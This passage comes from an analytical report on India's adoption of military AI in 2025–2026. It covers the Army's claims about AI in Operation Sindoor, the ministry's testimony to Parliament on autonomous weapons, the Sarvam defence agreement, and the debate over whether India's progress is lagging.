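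India cited the framework again on 21 October 2026, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a governing-party member of the Lok Sabha, said India had developed "a domestic framework for evaluating the trustworthiness of AI in defence", according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026). The principles she mentioned, including reliability, safety and transparency, match ETAI's. IANS does not mention any system that had passed or failed the evaluation.

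## Wartime use, a private partner and the dispute over pace, 2025–2026

In October 2025 the Indian Army publicly described how it had used AI during Operation Sindoor, the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025 that followed a terrorist attack at Pahalgam in Kashmir.

### What the Army says it used

Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Army's information systems during the operation, briefed reporters in Delhi on 6 October. He said that home-grown software and AI tools had sped up decisions and given commanders a clearer view of the battlefield, according to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025). The Army combined 23 applications to build that view and to assess damage after strikes, ThePrint reported. Some of the 23 may have been ordinary software. The main AI tools were:

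- The Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System (ECAS), which brings together and analyses electronic intelligence, such as the signals that enemy radars give off.
- Trinetra, which gives commanders a single operational and intelligence picture. It works with Project Sanjay, a surveillance system that merges feeds from sensors on the ground and in the air.
- Predictive models, which estimated where Pakistani guns and missile units would be.
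- Weather forecasting tools. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Steered Planning and Targeting in Operation Sindoor, Army Says* described one of them, Anuman, as a planning aid.

ECAS closely resembles the Rs 73.9 crore signals intelligence project that DRDO's AI laboratory was already working on before the 2019 order. If they are the same system, DAIPA and its budget contributed little to it.

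The most striking claim was a figure of 94% accuracy, which The Tribune's *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor* applied to hits. In the words ThePrint quoted, however, Sahni said that modelling and live feeds had let the Army pinpoint where a gun or missile unit would be, which is different from hitting it. The Army does not appear to have explained how many predictions it checked, how close a prediction had to be to count as accurate, or how often the model predicted equipment where there was none.

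Accounts of the data differ too. The Tribune reported that the Army used AI to process 26 years of historical data and so learned about the Pakistan Army's movements. Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026) described the 26 years of data as weather data. The Tribune was reporting on the briefing itself, so its version is more likely to be correct.

All of this comes from the Army, and Sahni was praising systems he had been in charge of. He named the tools and described their tasks, so his briefing is fairly good evidence that soldiers used them, but it is poor evidence of how much they helped. The same applies to a claim about an earlier clash. Joshi reported that Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana, head of India's Strategic Forces Command, told a summit in February 2026 that predictive AI had helped the Army counter Chinese troops at Yangtse, on the disputed border, in December 2022. Observers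 had previously assumed that the United States had warned India.

Sahni also promised the military a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, within about six months, which meant around April 2026. The Army does not appear to have announced the model, and that spring the ministry was discussing models with private companies.

### What the ministry told Parliament

*Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, published on 30 March 2026 by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives a broader official account, covering AI across the Indian government. Its defence chapter does not mention Operation Sindoor, although defence officials testified in June 2025, less than two months after the fighting.

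The committee asked which AI applications the forces were using for surveillance, intelligence and warfare. The ministry named face recognition and the translation of speech and text, and said other tools were still in development. Sahni described far more than this a few months later. The ministry may have kept the rest secret, or the officials who replied may have come mainly from DRDO and DDP and known more about what their own organisations were building than about what the Army was using.

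Other answers also described development more clearly than use. Asked whether robots were working in border areas or were still experimental, the ministry listed machines it had "developed", such as Daksh, a remotely operated vehicle for handling improvised bombs, but did not say where any of them were working. It was more definite about avalanches, saying that a DRDO laboratory was using machine learning to forecast them in the Himalayas.

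Of the 14 categories in the ministry's list of project areas, 13 matched categories of the 75 products from the 2022 exhibition. The only addition was generative AI, specifically virtual assistants built on LLMs. The ministry described six of the older categories as "new domains/ projects", including cyber security, logistics and lethal autonomous weapon systems. The projects within each category may have changed, but there is no evidence of this in the list.

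The ministry acknowledged that military data was fragmented, often classified and not standardised, that there was a "definite gap" in data suitable for training AI, and that India depended on imported graphics processors (GPUs). It called several measures essential, including a classified data and computing network, test ranges with common standards, and open technical standards. The 2018 task force had recommended much of this, and about seven years later the ministry still listed it as work to be done. That is stronger evidence of slow implementation than any its critics have produced.

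### Autonomous weapons and "unintended outcomes"

ThePrint's *India developing lethal autonomous weapon systems, database of citizens' crime risk* (2026) led with the weapons entry. The ministry gave no details of that entry, and in 2022 it had listed a flare dispenser and a towing aid for artillery under the same heading, so the entry alone does not show that India was building weapons that choose their own targets.

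According to the ministry's evidence, DRDO was also developing software to help unmanned submarines, torpedoes and underwater mines detect and classify targets. One of its laboratories was working on a system that finds, tracks, identifies and locks on to targets, and another had field-tested AI for missiles. Because communicating with a weapon under water is hard, software that classifies targets for a torpedo or mine could end up determining what the weapon attacks.

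The committee also asked about the risks of such weapons. The ministry replied that machine learning is "not amenable for verified decision making" and so is likely to lead to "unintended outcomes". A trained model's behaviour comes from its data, and engineers cannot check in advance what it will do in every situation. The ministry thought "semi-automatic control", with AI making recommendations, could work very well. In the same answer, it praised autonomous weapons for extending the battlefield and keeping soldiers out of danger, and complained that autonomy had no agreed definition.

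This amounts to a preference for human control, not a rule. The ministry cited the ETAI framework, human oversight of critical operations and monitoring of systems after deployment, but did not mention any ethics or safety review by the DAIC.

The committee did not press the point in its recommendations, where one paragraph on defence repeats the ministry's answer and asks to hear "the way-out to the challenges". PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* lists no recommendation specific to defence. The committee oversees the electronics ministry, and defence was one of many subjects in its report, so it was unlikely to examine military AI closely.

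### The turn to private developers

The ministry had told the committee that the nation needed LLMs for "strategic applications". In 2026 the ministry looked for them outside DRDO and the state-owned companies.

The main candidate was Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up. It was one of 12 organisations that the IndiaAI Mission, the government's civilian AI programme, had selected to build Indian models, with Rs 246.72 crore in financial and computing support, according to the Press Information Bureau. Sarvam unveiled two language models in February 2026 and launched Chanakya, a division for defence and national security, in March. Firstpost reported that the division's systems would serve businesses and strategic users.

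In April the Economic Times reported that Sarvam and other Indian AI laboratories were in advanced talks with the ministry about a Rs 300 crore centre of excellence. It attributed the news to officials with knowledge of the matter, according to an excerpt in Telecom Live's *Art of AI war*. Business Today reported that the centre would train AI on Indian data, including terrain and climate data, for surveillance, reconnaissance and decision support. Beyond language models, the planners mainly wanted the capacity to process data from many sensors on an industrial scale.

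Business Today discussed the plan alongside a dispute in the United States, where Anthropic had objected to the use of its Claude model for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A military that relies on a foreign company's model is subject to that company's terms and to the policies of the company's home government.

Rs 300 crore would equal three years of DAIPA's original allocation, but only about 0.04% of the 2026–27 defence budget, which PRS Legislative Research puts at Rs 784,678 crore. The ministry does not appear to have confirmed the centre or announced its opening. The centre is separate from the Bharat Electronics AI centre in Pune, which Rajnath Singh inaugurated in February (Aviation & Defence Universe, 2026).

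In May, officials said the ministry was still talking to Sarvam and BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay, about how to fit Indian models into existing defence systems (Priyadarshini, 2026, *India Eyes Homegrown AI for Defence*).

### The Sarvam agreement

On 27 October 2026 Sarvam announced a five-year memorandum of understanding with HQ IDS, according to Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026). It covers the Army, Navy and Air Force and the joint organisations under HQ IDS. Sarvam is to design, develop and deploy applications for operations, training and decision support, and then provide technical support.

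Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026) reports that all three services will share foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks), infrastructure for AI agents, and systems for interpreting maps and sensor data. Chanakya, which Sarvam keeps behind a firewall from its other business, will build the framework. It will use models such as Sarvam 105B, one of two the company unveiled in February.

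The focus areas include "target acquisition" and combining data "across the sensor-to-shooter loop", the chain from detecting a target to firing at it. These uses go well beyond an assistant for staff officers. Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) described the areas of collaboration more mildly as AI applications, research, knowledge management, training and decision support.

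Humans are to keep oversight of "operational decisions", a phrase the public accounts do not define. It could mean that an officer must approve every target, or only that an officer supervises a system and can stop it. The difference matters most when a system proposes targets faster than anyone can check them.

None of these reports gives a value for the agreement. It is an umbrella framework under which the parties still have to take up individual projects, so it does not show that the services have bought or fielded anything. The shared models it promises may be its most useful part. IANS reported that lessons from one service's projects could inform the next service's projects, the kind of exchange that Hooda and other critics had found missing.

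The government has supported Sarvam's model-building, is now a customer and may become a shareholder. Free Press Journal, citing the Economic Times, reported that the government was expected to take 1–2% of Sarvam in return for support under the IndiaAI Mission. A stake that small is unlikely to sway a defence purchase. A more serious risk is that if all three services build their applications on one company's models, they will find it hard to switch to a better supplier.

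### A preference for Indian models

Thirteen days after the Sarvam announcement, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask critical sectors, including defence and aerospace, to prioritise Indian models and avoid foreign companies' frontier systems.

Such a policy would protect the forces if a foreign supplier cut off access or changed its terms. It would also shut them out of stronger models, since India is still well behind the United States and China, as Joshi acknowledged. Indian models would still run largely on imported processors, and the ministry had told Parliament that breaking that reliance would take a government initiative.

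### Who is in charge now?

The accounts of the Sarvam agreement do not mention the DAIC or DAIPA. Business Standard reported that HQ IDS would be "facilitating" the work across the services.

DAIPA still existed when the ministry gave its evidence to the committee. The ministry said DAIPA helped service headquarters and DPSUs identify uses for AI and take up projects, and dealt with data sharing and infrastructure. That is close to its 2019 mandate, but the ministry did not name any project that DAIPA had started or paid for. The DAIC appears only in passing, as something future plans would build on.

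HQ IDS therefore seems to have taken the lead on foundation models, at least in public. However, the ministry does not appear to have amended the 2019 order or formally transferred DAIPA's duties or money to the joint staff. The DAIC may also have approved the agreement privately, and Sarvam had little reason to mention a ministerial committee in its announcement.

The change makes sense because HQ IDS is closer to the users than DDP is. But HQ IDS can only offer the Navy a shared model. It can't make the Navy hand over sonar recordings to train that model.

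### The dispute over pace

Joshi, a fellow at the Observer Research Foundation, a New Delhi think tank, made the critics' case in February 2026, arguing that the services had not integrated their data and that India had too little computing power. He also cited Subimal Bhattacharji, a technology adviser, who saw a "productive tension between ambition and institutional inertia" and blamed procurement officials, rivalry between the services and a risk-averse culture.

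A former Vice Chief of the Army disagreed in The Week's *Thinking faster in future wars*, writing that the picture of India as a laggard in defence technology "no longer holds when it comes to AI". He argued that AI surveillance was already operating along the borders with China and Pakistan, and that the forces were deploying AI to counter drones, defend networks and train pilots.

The best test is what the forces have actually fielded:

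| System | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|
| ECAS, Trinetra, predictive and weather tools | The Army says it used them in May 2025 |
| Predictive tools at Yangtse | A serving general says the Army used them in December 2022 |
| Swarm of attack drones with a range of at least 50 km | The Army acquired it in February 2023, according to Joshi |
| 200 AI-powered drones for swarm attacks | The Air Force has a contract, according to Joshi, who does not mention delivery |
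| Face recognition and translation | The ministry told Parliament they were in current use |
| Border surveillance | The former Vice Chief calls it operational, without naming systems or numbers |
| XFace (face recognition), deepfake detector, driver-fatigue monitor | The Army exhibited them in February 2026 |

Most of the evidence comes from the Army. This is consistent with Joshi's worry about integration but supports it only weakly, because he thought it unlikely that the Air Force and Navy were inactive. The ministry's description of its data supports the worry better. The Sarvam agreement does too, because the services would have less need of a common set of models if they already had one.

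Joshi's figure for computing power is less reliable. He compared India's roughly 38,000 GPUs with hundreds of thousands in China and millions in the United States. According to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, India's 38,231 GPUs are a subsidised civilian pool that start-ups and researchers rent through the IndiaAI Mission. The figure is neither the country's total nor the military's share. DRDO has its own facility for training large models, but the ministry does not appear to have published how many GPUs the facility has. Joshi is probably still right about the shortage, because the ministry told the committee that the defence sector lacked computing infrastructure.

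The evidence on inertia is mixed. The Army displayed a swarm of 75 drones at a parade in 2021 and acquired its first offensive swarm about two years later, which is quick for a new kind of weapon. But the LLM that Sahni promised seems to have missed its target date.

In *A Halting Turn*, Mukherjee (2026) described an "archaic, slow and process driven procurement system" that start-ups face once they have a product ready to deploy. His short commentary for Carnegie India covers military reform in general and does not discuss AI projects, and he judged the reforms largely positive. But the complaint fits the record of iDEX, which has signed far more contracts with innovators than have led to purchases, although some of the contracts may have been too recent to lead to a sale. Mukherjee also noted that India still had no joint theatre commands, which would put units of all three services under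 one commander. A joint commander would have a reason to demand shared data and more authority to get it.

The former Vice Chief concedes much of this. In the same article, he wrote that India lacked a clear doctrine for military AI despite having the DAIC and DAIPA, that adoption could become fragmented, and that start-ups' prototypes were hard to turn into lasting capability. He is right that the Army has moved beyond exhibitions, and Operation Sindoor is his best evidence. But Joshi was comparing India with China, its main rival. India could use AI in a war and still be behind China, and nothing in the article shows that it has caught up.
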